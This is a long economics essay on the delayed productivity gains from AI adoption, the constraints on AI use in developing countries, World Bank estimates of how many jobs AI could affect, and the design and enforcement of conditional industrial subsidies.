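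During the redesign, the firm in the table needs all its workers and may need extra staff. Afterwards, it needs only about 93 workers if it cannot sell more than 100 units. An evaluation during the redesign would find low productivity and no job losses, and both findings could be out of date two years later.

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests the theory using Census Bureau surveys of American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. It covers AI used in factories, such as systems that inspect products or predict breakdowns. Factories that adopted AI became less productive and less profitable in the short run. They accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Factories that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster.

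This pattern matches the theory's prediction. It is also a warning about employment, because these factories shed workers even while their productivity was falling. Older businesses had the largest productivity losses, and about a third of those losses came from factories abandoning structured management practices, such as systematic monitoring of production. So adopting AI can weaken one of the complements it needs. The later recovery is less well established because it applies to businesses that survived. If the adopters that did worst had closed by 2021, the remaining ones would look successful even if AI had done nothing for the average adopter.

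### What would count against the J-curve?

A theory that predicts poor results now and good results later can be used to excuse almost any failure. A supplier of useless software, or a ministry whose grants had achieved nothing, could claim that the firms involved were at the bottom of the J-curve. The theory is useful only if the people who invoke it accept evidence that would prove them wrong.

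Anyone who attributes a firm's flat productivity to a J-curve should be able to identify the unrecorded investment behind it. A firm that bought AI subscriptions but spent nothing on training or redesign has no unrecorded capital, so something else must explain its flat productivity. Executives' light use of AI explains the flat productivity in the February 2026 survey more simply than a J-curve does.

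Firms that invest more in reorganisation should also have a deeper dip in productivity and a larger gain afterwards than similar firms that bought the same technology at the same time but invested less. If they never overtake those firms, the theory is wrong about that technology. The comparison has to include firms that closed and separate the effects of reorganisation from those of improvements in AI itself. A firm that adopted a weak system in 2024 and did nothing else may be more productive in 2027 because the system has become far better. Its productivity would appear to follow a J-curve even though it made no intangible investment.

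Some spending that looks like investment may turn out to be a permanent expense. In a 2026 study by the software company Workday, cited by Hazan, people spent 37 to 40 percent of the time AI seemed to save them on reviewing and correcting its work. This checking is partly an investment in learning if the share falls as firms learn which results they can trust. If the share stays the same, checking is an ongoing expense that will not bring later gains.

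The economist Carl Benedikt Frey accepts that complementary investments take time but doubts that time is the main obstacle. After computers had spread through offices, American productivity growth rose from 1.4 to 2.7 percent a year between 1995 and 2005. Frey points out that the increase lasted barely a decade and hardly reached other countries, even though they had also bought computers. On this view, the gains depend on competition, regulation and new firms, and many places may never see them.

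A ministry that subsidises AI can ask firms from the start to record the hours they spend on training and redesign, and can name the year in which it will judge the results. This would help it avoid judging too early or accepting excuses for poor results. Without the records, it could not tell a firm that is still reorganising from one that has wasted the money.

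## Investments outside the firm: power, skills, finance and local adaptation

A firm can reorganize its production and train its staff, but it can't provide a national power grid or widespread literacy. Where these are missing, even a well-run firm gains little from technology. This shortage is a leading explanation for the inverted U in returns to R&D. It is also central to *World Development Report 2026*, the World Bank's study of what artificial intelligence can do for low- and middle-income countries.

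### What a firm cannot supply alone

Fewer than half the people in low-income countries have electricity. A factory can buy a diesel generator, but it loses the savings that come from sharing a power station with thousands of other customers. Building more power stations may not be enough either, because many distributors would still lose money on each extra unit they supply. According to the World Bank, governments in many developing countries make state-owned distributors sell power to rural households at below-market prices and reimburse them late for the difference. Many customers also don't pay their bills. The distributors therefore limit the hours of supply.

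About 3.4 billion people do not use mobile internet, but 3.1 billion of them live within reach of a signal, so new masts would help fewer than one in ten. High prices keep many of the others offline. After Kenya removed a 16 percent tax on handsets in 2009, purchases rose by 200 percent and internet penetration by more than 50 percent. Phones were already spreading quickly across Africa, so the tax cut probably explains only part of these increases.

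Firms train people to use their own machines, but they have less reason to teach general skills, because a worker who learns them can leave for a competitor. Firms are even less able to provide basic schooling. In sub-Saharan Africa, 89 percent of ten-year-olds cannot read and understand a simple text. A chatbot that people can telephone partly avoids the need to read. Callers in Botswana, Pakistan and Zambia had longer conversations with one such service as they got used to it. This shows that they found it usable, but not that it made them more productive.

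Finance also limits technology adoption, because banks are much more willing to lend against a machine, which they can seize and resell, than against a training course or a reorganised workshop. A firm with limited cash may therefore buy the equipment without the training and reorganisation that complement it.

*AI and the future of industry* (Labrunie, Fan and Leal-Ayala, 2026) also notes that one small manufacturer may not produce enough data to train an AI system, while a group of them could. Firms are reluctant to share production data because it can reveal their methods to rivals. The Chinese province of Shandong built a secure system for pooling industrial data and had launched 80 pilot projects with it by the end of 2024. The province recognised 12 of them as demonstration cases, but this official endorsement does not measure productivity.

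### Finding the scarcest input

Suppose a food-processing plant has a machine that can handle 100 tonnes a month. The plant has enough electricity for 60 tonnes, enough trained operators for 70 and enough cash to buy raw materials for 75. If every tonne needs all four inputs, then

output = min(100, 60, 70, 75) = 60

Adding a second machine or more operators would not raise output. Reliable power would raise it by 10 tonnes, to 70, where the shortage of operators would limit it. Real plants are more flexible, since operators can work overtime and owners can rent generators, but the example shows why a government can spend heavily on a real shortage without raising output.

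What firms pay to get around a shortage usually shows which input is scarcest. If owners run generators at several times the price of grid power, the main problem is probably electricity. If they poach each other's technicians while machines stand idle, it is probably skills. If profitable firms are eager to borrow at very high interest rates, finance is scarce, but if banks have money to lend and few firms want it, cheaper credit will achieve little. Dani Rodrik, Ricardo Hausmann and Andrés Velasco developed this approach for whole economies and called it growth diagnostics. It needs some care because a survey of existing firms would miss businesses that depend on constant power and may never have opened in a town where the power fails.

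The World Bank's survey covers 3,813 formal firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, with 392 in the United States for comparison. In the six developing countries, firms without AI most often cited a lack of knowledge or the cost as the reason. These reasons are hard to separate, because an owner who knows little about AI cannot easily judge whether it is worth the price. Firms that exported, innovated or had better management were more likely to use AI. The World Bank also tested access to finance but does not list it among the characteristics that predict adoption. Finance plausibly matters little for adopting chatbots, which are inexpensive, but it may matter more for machinery. The survey also excludes firms with fewer than five workers, although businesses with fewer than ten employ almost 90 percent of workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries.

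Lack of knowledge is one of the cheaper shortages to fix. In a study of more than 500 start-ups around the world, learning how other firms had used AI raised adoption by 44 percent and almost doubled revenue. A Czech programme that combined training with learning from other firms raised adoption by 26 percent. Older firms would probably gain less than start-ups, which are unusually willing to change how they work.

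Fixing one shortage tends to expose another. Google Health supplied clinics with an AI tool that examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes, which the clinics had lacked specialists to do. But the tool rejected more than a fifth of the nurses' photographs because the lighting in the rooms did not match the conditions in its training data. Uploads that took seconds in the laboratory took over a minute in the clinics, and one clinic lost its connection for two hours on one day of the study. A trial in a few ordinary clinics can reveal such problems before a ministry buys the tool for every clinic.

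Firms sometimes don't adopt a technology even though the power, skills, finance and local adaptation it needs are in place. Machines that cut and sew clothes automatically have existed for decades, but factories in Bangladesh, Cambodia and Viet Nam rarely use them because workers cost less. If a government treated this as a failure to adopt and subsidised the machines, it would encourage so-so automation.

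### Adopt, adapt, advance

The World Bank describes three ways to benefit from AI. A country can adopt existing tools, adapt them to local languages, institutions and working conditions, or advance the technology by building frontier models and the infrastructure to run them. Each needs more money and skill than the one before. The World Bank expects adaptation to bring developing countries the largest benefits.

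A medical tool in Nigeria shows what can go wrong without local adaptation. It was trained on data from high-income countries and recommended far more laboratory tests than Nigerian conditions warranted. Although the tool was meant to save resources, a doctor who followed its advice would have spent scarce money on tests of little value. British researchers' experience with a model for sorting patients with suspected COVID-19 is a cleaner test, because it involved one model and two populations. The model performed much worse on data from Viet Nam, where the patients were different.

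In Ghana, by contrast, the developers of a mathematics tutor called Rori built it for basic phones and weak networks. Pupils texted with it for two half-hour sessions a week and, over eight months, gained nearly a full year of learning, at a cost of about $5 each. Many of them could not have used a tutor that needed a laptop and fast internet. The trial did not compare Rori with an unadapted tutor, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from adaptation. It also measured learning rather than productivity at work, where any effect is years away.

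Adapting a model can be as simple as connecting it to local documents or as demanding as training it further on a large body of new text. Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, was built by further training Meta's Llama 3, and the project involved nearly 200 professionals from 15 countries. General models may catch up with such projects. Recent ones perform increasingly well in the 13 official languages of Mali. But a better model may still lack information about which tests a clinic in Lagos can afford, so spending on local records and local trials is likely to keep its value longer than spending on a local version of a model.

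### How many jobs could AI affect?

The World Bank (2026) published four estimates to support its view that developing countries have more to gain from AI and less to fear.

| Share of existing jobs | Low- and middle-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| At risk of automation by generative AI | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Could become more productive with AI | 16.2% | 18.7% |

The estimates start from an index by the International Labour Organization and NASK, a Polish research institute. The two organizations used surveys and expert judgement to score how well generative AI could do the tasks in each occupation, then combined the scores into a level of exposure for the occupation. The World Bank applied these levels to employment in 137 countries. It takes high exposure to mean that AI will probably automate the job, and medium exposure to mean that AI will probably help the person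 doing it. Poor countries score low mainly because more of their people work in farming, trade and construction, and fewer work at desks.

In the report's foreword, Indermit Gill writes that less than a tenth of jobs in developing economies are susceptible to automation, compared with more than a third in high-income ones. The first figure is compatible with 4.5 percent, but the second is far above 14.2 percent. Gill does not explain the difference, and adding the two rows of the table does not resolve it. The total for high-income countries is 32.9 percent, close to a third, but for developing countries it is 20.7 percent, more than twice a tenth.

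A different cutoff may be one reason. The World Bank counts roughly the top quarter of occupations as exposed. According to a note in the report, counting the top half instead would give much higher shares, similar to those in some other studies. No cutoff is obviously correct, so the gap between rich and poor countries is more reliable than any individual percentage.

These figures describe what AI could do with today's tasks and are not forecasts. They leave out whether firms will adopt AI, what it will cost, how much more customers will buy and what new tasks will appear. They also depend on how far AI advances. The World Bank projects that about 25 percent of jobs in developing countries will be exposed to AI by 2035 if progress is moderate, but more than half if AI becomes able to do physical work in factories and fields.

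The estimates draw on *Disruption without Dividend?* by Paweł Gmyrek, Mariana Viollaz and Hernan Winkler, which the World Bank lists as a background paper for the report. The paper is less hopeful than the foreword and is the source of the earlier finding that disruption may come before the productivity gains. The two views are compatible because AI can improve a job only if the worker has access to it. A clerk who processes invoices on an office computer can lose work as soon as the employer buys a subscription. A rural teacher who could use AI to plan lessons gains nothing if the school is offline, and 68 percent of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lacked consistent internet access in 2024.

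Suppose that nine tenths of the jobs at risk have the necessary connection, but only half of the jobs that could benefit do. The shares fall to about 4 percent at risk and 8 percent that could benefit. There are then two potential winners for every potential loser, down from nearly four. These proportions are invented, but they show why the losses in the first row of the table may occur sooner than the gains in the second.

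### Call centres and other export services

Few jobs in developing countries are at risk, but many of those are good ones. Call centres and other outsourced office work employ about 1.3 million people in the Philippines. In Kenya, information technology, finance and professional services provided only 2 percent of jobs but 19 percent of growth between 2006 and 2019, according to the World Bank. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have also built up service exports, in a region where educated young people already struggle to find work.

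There are signs that generative AI is reducing demand for some workers in developing countries. In South Asia, it reduced monthly job advertisements by about 20 percent in the white-collar occupations where it most easily replaces people. Advertisements across all jobs fell by only 1.6 percent, with larger falls at firms with foreign owners or customers. One large freelance platform reported that the work it sent to developing countries fell by 39 percent in 2025.

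Other research is less pessimistic. One study suggests that AI can increase outsourcing by making the workers more productive, and a background paper found no measurable effect on American trade in services. Past trade may not predict future trade, though, because AI systems that can hold a telephone conversation are improving quickly. Export services are also more exposed to displacement than most work in poor countries, because they already have the reliable power, fast internet and digital records that AI needs. Across 84 economies, ChatGPT's release clearly reduced advertisements for replaceable jobs in high-income countries, but the effect elsewhere was small and not statistically significant. Poor countries that build the missing complements should expect some job displacement as well as gains.

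### Cheap tools, national computing or better-equipped firms?

The World Bank would put cheap, widely used tools first. Five American companies expect to spend about $775 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, more than Argentina's GDP, so few countries can compete with them. Labrunie and colleagues put the cost of training one of the latest advanced models at over $100 million. That would pay for Rori for 20 million pupils if the cost stayed at $5 each.

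In *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, written for the Center for Global Development, Grigorian (2026) argues that many developing countries are already deep in debt and that governments often measure the full budgetary cost of AI industrial policy poorly. Tax exemptions and cheap electricity, which Uzbekistan offers to data centres, cost the state money without appearing in the budget as a grant. Attaching conditions to such incentives does not make them affordable. Grigorian instead favours improving governance and the business environment so that firms can use AI productively.

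Supporters of national computing projects reasonably worry about dependence. In January 2025 the American government announced limits on exports of AI chips to 120 countries, but withdrew them before they took effect. The share of leading new models that their makers release openly has also fallen since 2020, so free models may become harder to get. Companies may never serve languages whose speakers have little money. India responded by giving a local company, Sarvam AI, six months' use of more than 4,000 advanced chips, and the company has since released two large models.

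But a national data centre still needs foreign chips, so it mostly shifts a country's dependence on others rather than removing it. The World Bank prefers combining open models with computing power shared between neighbouring countries, and buying from several suppliers. For a small country, this is more convincing than a national project. The case for public computing is stronger in a country like India, which has many developers and several large languages to serve.

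In October 2026 Rafael Proenca urged a third priority, building up AI-equipped capital in firms. In a factory, this could mean cameras that find defects or sensors that predict breakdowns. The World Bank's survey gives the idea some support, because cheap tools have spread without changing much. Firms in the six developing countries mostly use AI to find information, write and translate. Only 10 percent use it to automate processes or run AI agents, compared with 24 percent in the United States. The adoption gap between the United States and the six countries is 9 percentage points among small firms but 24 points among firms with 20 or more workers.

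Equipment of this kind needs steady power, technicians and a firm large enough to use it, so it suits Mexico or Thailand better than a country where most people work for themselves. It is also riskier for workers. American factories that adopted industrial AI cut staff even as their productivity fell. Cheap tools carry less risk, but the Kenyan trial of an AI adviser found no clear average benefit, which suggests that access alone may not achieve much.

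### Ranking the investments

The ranking below is based on the strength of the evidence, not the size of the need. None of the studies measured displacement directly, so the second column is based mostly on whether employment rose or fell at the firms that got help.

| Investment | Rank for productivity | Rank for limiting displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and practical training | 1 | 2 |
| Local adaptation of tools | 2 | 3 |
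| Power and internet | 3 | 4 |
| Finance for equipment | 4 | 1 |
| National computing projects | 5 | 5 |

Advice and training come first for productivity because experiments support them, including the Indian consulting trial. Local adaptation has worked well for particular tools. In the Indian state of Telangana, for example, AI weather forecasts saved some farmers as much as $560 each. But one tool's success is weak evidence that another will work. Power and internet rank third because the AI studies mostly measure their effect on use rather than productivity. In Mali, a more reliable app more than doubled the chance that health workers made their minimum number of home visits. But where the electricity is off for most of the day, power should come first because little else will work without it.

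Finance has the best evidence on displacement. Finnish grants and American tax breaks for equipment raised employment at the firms that benefited, though neither detectably raised productivity. This evidence comes from rich countries and mostly concerns ordinary machinery, so it may not apply to AI. Advice has a mixed record, since employment grew at the Colombian firms and, if anything, fell at the Indian mills. It is reasonable to guess that adapted tools displace few people when they do work for which specialists are scarce, but nobody has tested this. Power and internet help firms both to expand and to automate. National computing projects rank last in both columns because there is no good evidence that they raise productivity across other firms or protect jobs.

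Finance would no longer be the first priority if the money mainly paid for replacing people. The World Bank warns that tax systems can encourage this. American firms pay less than 5 percent tax on automation equipment and software, but have paid an average of 25 percent on labour over the past four decades. If a task costs $100 in wages or $110 in software before tax, taxes of 25 and 5 percent raise those costs to $125 and $115.50. The firm then buys the software even though it costs more before tax. A grant for the software would widen the difference.

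## How a conditional subsidy works and what enforcement requires

A government that subsidises equipment can attach conditions to its use, such as training for the firm's machinists. Michelin said that its French tax credit had no such conditions.

### What counts as a condition

*Industrial Policy with Conditionalities* (Mazzucato and Rodrik, 2023) defines conditionality as the framework that sets out what a firm must do in return for a public benefit, such as a grant, a cheap loan, a government contract or relief from a regulation. The definition excludes behaviour that the benefit already rewards. For example, a subsidy for exports already gives firms a reason to export more. It becomes conditional if the government also asks exporters for something that the subsidy does not reward and that they would normally see as a cost, such as higher wages or cleaner production.

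In the 1960s, South Korea and Taiwan gave cheap credit and tax incentives to firms that met export targets. Mazzucato and Rodrik count those targets as conditions, which seems to contradict their point about export subsidies. The two may be consistent, because cheap credit by itself rewards borrowing, so an export target adds a further requirement.

Rules about who can apply are sometimes conditions too. A rule that admits only firms with clean technology works as a condition if some firms adopt the technology to qualify. A rule that admits only small firms is not a condition, because it isn't meant to change what firms do.

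*Regulating via Conditionality* (Bulfone, Ergen and Maggor, 2025) uses a wider definition, which covers all the regulatory instruments a state uses to align companies' behaviour with public goals beyond profit, including quotas for production, investment and exports. Under this definition, a grant for a machine is conditional if the firm must prove it bought the machine, whereas the narrower definition treats the purchase as the purpose of the grant and not as a condition. The wider definition suits research on how states exert power over companies, but the narrower one makes it easier to see what the public gets beyond the purchase, which matters more when the purchase alone may not bring productivity gains or jobs.

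### The terms of the deal

Mazzucato and Rodrik compare programmes along four dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | What the firm must do | AstraZeneca agreed to supply the Oxford COVID-19 vaccine without profit during the pandemic |
| Flexibility | Whether the terms are fixed or negotiable | Bidders for Scottish offshore wind leases write their own commitments to local suppliers |
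| Risks and rewards | Who bears losses and who shares gains | Israeli firms that receive R&D grants pay royalties only if they make a profit |
| Measurement | How the state checks compliance | The German state bank KfW cancels part of a building loan once experts have certified the building's energy efficiency |

Some conditions on a firm's behaviour are meant to keep the resulting product affordable, and others to steer the firm towards a social goal such as lower emissions. A government can also require the firm to share its profits with the state or to reinvest them, for instance in research or training.

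Firms must meet some conditions before they qualify for support (ex ante). Other conditions apply later (ex post), when firms must meet targets to keep their support or get more. Advance conditions are easier to enforce because the government can refuse to pay. But a firm cannot prove in advance that it will still be training its machinists in five years.

Bulfone and colleagues also distinguish between hard-coded and soft-coded conditions, terms borrowed from computer programming. A hard-coded condition is a fixed requirement that officials can check directly, such as producing in the country or spending a set amount on research. A soft-coded condition changes how a company makes decisions or deals with others, without specifying the result. The state might take shares in the company or put an independent director on its board. In the 1980s, the US Department of Defense drew 14 semiconductor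 manufacturers into a consortium to catch up with Japanese competitors. During the pandemic, Canada required large employers that took emergency loans to keep disclosing their current and expected greenhouse gas emissions.

Soft-coded conditions are harder to enforce because there is no single result to measure. They are most useful when nobody yet knows what to require. If a government had required firms in 2024 to train their staff on a particular AI system, much of that training would now be out of date. A requirement to agree a new training plan with staff every year would have stayed relevant for longer, although a firm could satisfy it with a plan that nobody followed. Most programmes mix the two types.

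### When a firm joins and when it complies

A simple model shows why a condition can exist on paper and change nothing. A government offers a subsidy S for a project. Without the subsidy the project would bring the firm a gain of b, which is negative if the project would lose money. Complying with the condition costs the firm c. A firm that intends to comply will join, rather than do nothing, if

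S + b > c

Now suppose the government pays the whole subsidy at the start. The firm has the money whether or not it complies. If it breaks its promise, there is a probability p that the government will enforce the agreement and recover a sum K. Complying is cheaper than cheating only if

p × K > c

The subsidy S does not appear in this second condition. A larger subsidy leads more firms to sign, but it does not make them comply unless it also increases the sum the state can recover.

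Suppose S and K are both €10 million and c is €3 million. If p is 0.2, cheating costs a firm €2 million on average, less than the €3 million cost of complying, so it cheats. If p is 0.4, cheating costs €4 million on average, so the firm complies. The break-even value of p is 0.3. A firm that also worries about its reputation will comply at a lower p.

Weak enforcement can also attract the wrong firms. Suppose a project would lose €7.5 million without the subsidy. With the subsidy, a firm that intended to comply would still lose €0.5 million (10 − 7.5 − 3). If p is 0.2, a firm that intended to cheat could expect to gain €0.5 million (10 − 7.5 − 2), so only firms that intended to cheat would apply for projects like this one.

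Enforcing a clawback, the right to recover support from a firm that breaks its commitments, takes three steps, and each can fail. Officials have to notice the breach, ministers have to be willing to act, and the courts have to support them. If the chances are 80, 50 and 75 percent, the probability of enforcement, p, is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.3, which only just reaches the break-even point. Ministers' willingness may be the hardest part to improve, because taking €10 million from a struggling employer could force it to close. A firm that expects ministers to give in has little to fear from a clawback.

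The sum the state can recover matters as much as the probability of enforcement. If the firm has spent the money and has only €2 million left to seize, even certain enforcement is too weak to deter a breach. But a state can threaten to take more than it gave. Bulfone and colleagues recount that South Korean companies that missed their export targets lost their access to cheap credit, and that the state sometimes transferred their assets to competitors. In Israel, a company that moved state-funded technology abroad without permission could lose future funding and face criminal charges.

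### Paying after the results are in

A government that doubts it can recover a subsidy can hold part of it back. Suppose it pays €5 million at the start and the other €5 million only after an inspector verifies the results. If inspections are reliable, a firm that ignores the condition loses the second €5 million. Complying costs only €3 million, so the firm complies even if the government could never recover the first payment.

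This works because the firm has to show that it has earned the money, so the government no longer has to win a case against it. Inspectors still have to be competent and honest. If they catch only half of all breaches, cheating costs the firm €2.5 million on average, which is too little to deter it. They need to catch more than 60 percent.

Several governments use this approach. A wind developer in Scotland cannot get its final lease if it has spent less than 25 percent of what it promised in its final supply-chain plan. Under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories, the US Commerce Department pays in instalments as companies reach milestones. It can also suspend payments, recover earlier ones and bar a company from future funding.

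Holding money back costs the firm, which has to finance the project while it waits. At an interest rate of 7 percent, €5 million paid in two years is worth only about €4.4 million today. A large company can absorb that, but a small workshop that cannot borrow may be unable to start, even though this kind of firm most needs the help.

The firm also has to trust the government to pay. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that a future minister will make the second payment, complying is worth only €2.5 million to it, so it will not comply. Countries that often cancel programmes therefore find it harder to enforce conditions by withholding payments, for the same reason that they struggle to encourage long-term investment.

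### Would the firm have done it anyway?

Additionality is the part of an outcome that would not have happened without public support. In the model, it depends on b. If b is negative, the project would lose money by itself, and the firm invests only because of the subsidy. If b is positive, the firm would have invested anyway, so the subsidy adds no investment. The public then pays €10 million only to have the condition met, although meeting it costs the firm €3 million and the firm would have accepted any offer above that.

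The condition may also have no effect, because a firm that already planned to train its staff can promise to do so at no extra cost.

Firms know b and c much better than officials do and have good reason to mislead them, because a firm gets more money if it convinces a ministry that the project would lose money and that the condition would be expensive. The ministry can ask for financial forecasts, but the firm writes them.

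The European Union normally restricts subsidies to individual companies, but makes exceptions for Important Projects of Common European Interest, in fields such as batteries and hydrogen. Companies have to document their funding gap and show that the project would not happen in the same form without aid. Schmitz writes in *Industrial Policy Conditionality* that approval routinely takes four to five years, so Germany lets companies start investing at their own risk before they have it. But a company that can start without aid has trouble proving that it needs any. An early start doesn't prove that the aid is unnecessary, because a company that is 90 percent sure of approval might begin a project that it would abandon if the aid fell through.

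Governments have some ways to reduce the firms' advantage. Under Germany's climate contracts for heavy industry, companies bid for the smallest subsidy per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. If there are enough bidders, a company that exaggerates its needs may lose to a rival that asks for less. In the World Bank report *Industrial Policy for Development*, Fernandes and Reed (2026) recommend that firms invest their own money alongside the state's. This discourages firms from proposing projects they do not believe in, but not from seeking subsidies for projects they would have carried out anyway.

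Profit-sharing reduces the cost of mistakes in awarding subsidies, though it does not prevent them. The CHIPS Act programme requires companies with large projects to pay the government part of any returns that far exceed their forecasts, so a company that understated its expected profits to get a bigger subsidy has to hand some of the money back.

Mazzucato and Rodrik treat additionality as one of two tests of success. The other, which they consider much harder, is whether the result was worth its cost to the public. A condition may lead a firm to train 100 people who would otherwise have gone untrained, but still cost more than the local college would have charged to teach them.

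### The case for conditions and the case against

Supporters of conditions believe public money should buy something the public wants. In an article published by the IMF (2024), Mazzucato describes the return of industrial policy as an opportunity for a new social contract between the public and private sectors, and between capital and labour.

A related argument is that a government backing risky innovation will inevitably back some failures, and if it has no stake in the successes, taxpayers cover the losses while shareholders keep the gains. One objection is that governments already share in the gains through taxes on profits and wages. Society also benefits when other firms learn from the innovation, and Mazzucato and Rodrik count this as a return as long as patents are not too strong or too broad. Explicit profit-sharing was rare in the programmes they studied.

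The most important productivity argument for conditions is that a firm has less reason to improve if it can keep its subsidy without doing so. The economist Alice Amsden attributed South Korea's success partly to "reciprocity", her term for the state demanding performance in return for its help. Export targets suited this approach because foreign customers had no reason to favour Korean firms, so export sales gave officials fairly independent evidence of which firms were becoming competitive. Many newer conditions lack such a test. The number of people a firm reports training, for example, doesn't measure whether they learned anything.

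But every condition also adds to c. Suppose the subsidy and the project together are worth €10 million to a firm, and each condition costs it €3 million. The firm will accept three conditions, which cost €9 million. If the government adds a fourth, the total rises to €12 million and the firm will turn down the subsidy, so the first three conditions won't apply either.

Schmitz sees this kind of deterrence in the European projects. Of the EU's 27 member states, 14 have never taken part in one. Conditions are unlikely to be the only reason, since a small country may lack suitable companies or the money to support them. But long, complicated applications favour firms and governments that are good at paperwork, even if other firms are better at making batteries. Some companies also keep their projects just below €50 million to avoid the clawback rules that apply above that level.

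A condition can exclude the firms a government most wants. Companies in these European projects often have to show innovation beyond the global state of the art. For the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, that would mean building a more advanced factory in Europe than it has at home. Taiwan would have reason to object, because other countries' reliance on its chips gives them an incentive to protect it.

Detailed conditions can also stop firms from finding better methods. Mazzucato and Rodrik accept this and argue that governments should set the goal but let firms choose the method. For example, a developer might have to meet a net-zero standard but could choose between timber and low-carbon concrete.

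Schmitz doubts that governments can always specify the goal for new technologies. South Korea could set strict targets because its companies were learning to make things that others already made. When nobody knows which technology will succeed, Schmitz prefers milestones that officials can revise, more evaluation afterwards and some tolerance of failure. That is sensible, but in the model, enforcement becomes less likely if a firm can renegotiate a milestone whenever it falls behind. Simple rules avoid some of these problems. Under the US Inflation Reduction Act, much of which was repealed in 2025, companies could often qualify for tax credits by meeting published thresholds, such as a minimum share of domestic content. Schmitz considers such rules cruder than the EU's project-by-project reviews but easier to use in industries that change quickly.

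The remaining objection is capture, in which officials who negotiate with companies end up serving them. Mazzucato and Rodrik reply that a passive state is even easier to capture, and that conditions create a healthy tension between the two sides. Their reply is only partly convincing. Demanding something in return makes a subsidy less of a gift, but each negotiable condition gives companies something new to lobby about. Fixed, published criteria leave less room for lobbying, though they suit individual firms less well.

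### Embedded autonomy

The sociologist Peter Evans used the term "embedded autonomy" for the relationship with business that effective industrial policy needs. Officials are embedded if they have enough contact with firms to know what those firms can do and what holds them back. They are autonomous if they can pursue public goals and discipline firms without firms controlling them. In the model, embeddedness helps officials estimate b and c, and autonomy raises p.

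An independent agency that rarely talks to firms may set conditions that none of them can meet, while one that has close contacts but no independence ends up serving the companies it is supposed to supervise. Evans compared South Korea with the less successful cases of India and Brazil, and found that the countries differed less in their formal policies than in how they managed the relationship with firms over time.

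Fernandes and Reed describe two extremes. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry had a small, highly selective staff that lobbyists found hard to influence. At its peak it controlled cheap loans, foreign currency, tariff protection and tax holidays, so companies had a lot to lose by defying it. Ghana's Industrial Development Corporation had little protection from politicians. The economist Arthur Lewis, an early adviser, complained that members of parliament and other influential people expected it to hire regardless of merit and lend without security.

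Few countries could build a ministry like Japan's, but Fernandes and Reed think small specialised agencies can now do much of what it did. Officials are better educated than they were, and some of these agencies can pay more than the ordinary civil service. Economies are also more open, so no single ministry needs to control every policy, and exports make it easier to see whether a supported industry can compete. The argument is plausible, but Fernandes and Reed acknowledge there is little rigorous research on how well most of these agencies perform.

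They are less clear about when support should end. One part of their report recommends ending it automatically after three to five years and another after ten, and they warn that automatic rules may end support too early. A fixed end date also works only if politicians keep to it. Argentina's tax incentives for manufacturers in Tierra del Fuego, in the far south, were due to expire in 2007 and now run until 2038 for some industries.

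### Who wants conditions enforced?

A well-designed condition achieves little if the government cannot get it passed or is afraid to enforce it. Bulfone and colleagues group the political influences on this into institutions, coalitions, ideas and global pressures.

Democracies can discipline companies, as France, Japan and Germany have done and as South Korea and Taiwan continued to do after they democratised. A powerful central agency works best where the public supports an active state, but where industrial policy is unpopular, a small agency that attracts little attention, such as DARPA, the US military's research funder, may achieve more. Many officials learned their economics when governments distrusted intervention, so they may hesitate to do more than offer incentives.

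Global pressures can weaken or strengthen a government's ability to impose conditions on companies. A multinational company can threaten to invest elsewhere, which weakens most governments' bargaining position. China avoided this problem in the 2000s because foreign companies wanted access to its market, so it could demand local production and technology in return. Rivalry with China later helped win support from both American parties for conditions in the CHIPS Act.

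The EU has attached conditions less systematically than the United States did under President Biden. One reason is that only €3.3 billion of the €43 billion planned for the EU's own Chips Act comes from the EU budget. National governments and companies are supposed to provide the rest, so the European Commission has less power to set terms. Trade unions also had less influence on the EU's programmes than on Biden's. However, some of the protections that American firms had to accept as conditions are already well established in Europe, so weaker conditions do not necessarily leave European workers worse off.

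The sociologist Vivek Chibber has long argued that discipline depends on the balance of power between the state and business. In his comparison of South Korea and India, as summarised by Bulfone and colleagues, Korean companies accepted discipline because they needed the state's help to compete abroad. Indian companies, protected from imports at home, had less need to improve and campaigned successfully against discipline.

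Chibber's lecture *The Return of Industrial Policy* (2026) considers what happens when business controls industrial policy and how the state could ally with labour. A government that relies on companies to invest is reluctant to punish them, so it needs an organised ally with its own reasons for wanting the conditions enforced. Union members can also notice breaches that an inspector would miss, since they work in the factory every day.

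Some historical evidence supports this. In Israel after the Second World War, the state imposed conditions partly by working with enterprises that the trade union federation owned. Unions also helped to build coalitions for industrial upgrading in Finland, Denmark and Sweden. But if Chibber's account of South Korea is right, strong unions are not essential, because discipline there depended on what companies needed from the state. A union that wants to protect existing jobs also may not press for a condition that raises productivity.

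### Matching the tool to the country

Fernandes and Reed examine 15 tools of industrial policy and assess which countries can use them. They consider the size of the market that local firms can reach, the government's fiscal space (its ability to raise or borrow money) and its "bandwidth", the part of state capacity that allows officials to deal with many firms and industries at once. The table is based on the minimum requirements in the report's closing policy brief.

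| Tools | What a country needs |
|---|---|
| Industrial parks, bans on exporting raw commodities, devaluing the currency | None of the three |
| Skills programmes, help in reaching new markets, quality standards and testing | Bandwidth |
| Import tariffs | Large market |
| Export subsidies, tax credits for R&D | Fiscal space |
| Technology transfer in return for market access, local content rules | Bandwidth and a large market |
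| Production subsidies, innovation subsidies | Bandwidth and fiscal space |
| Public procurement from local firms, subsidies for consumers | All three |

Fernandes and Reed also rank the tools by how wise they are to use, not only by whether they are feasible. Any country can devalue its currency, for example, but that may cause inflation and provoke retaliation. Their first choices tackle a market failure directly, as a training programme does when firms train too few people. Tariffs are a second choice because they raise prices for consumers and for firms that need imported parts. Yet low-income countries, most of which have small markets, charge the highest tariffs, averaging 12 percent compared with 5 percent in high-income countries. Part of the reason may be that tariffs bring in revenue, while subsidies cost money.

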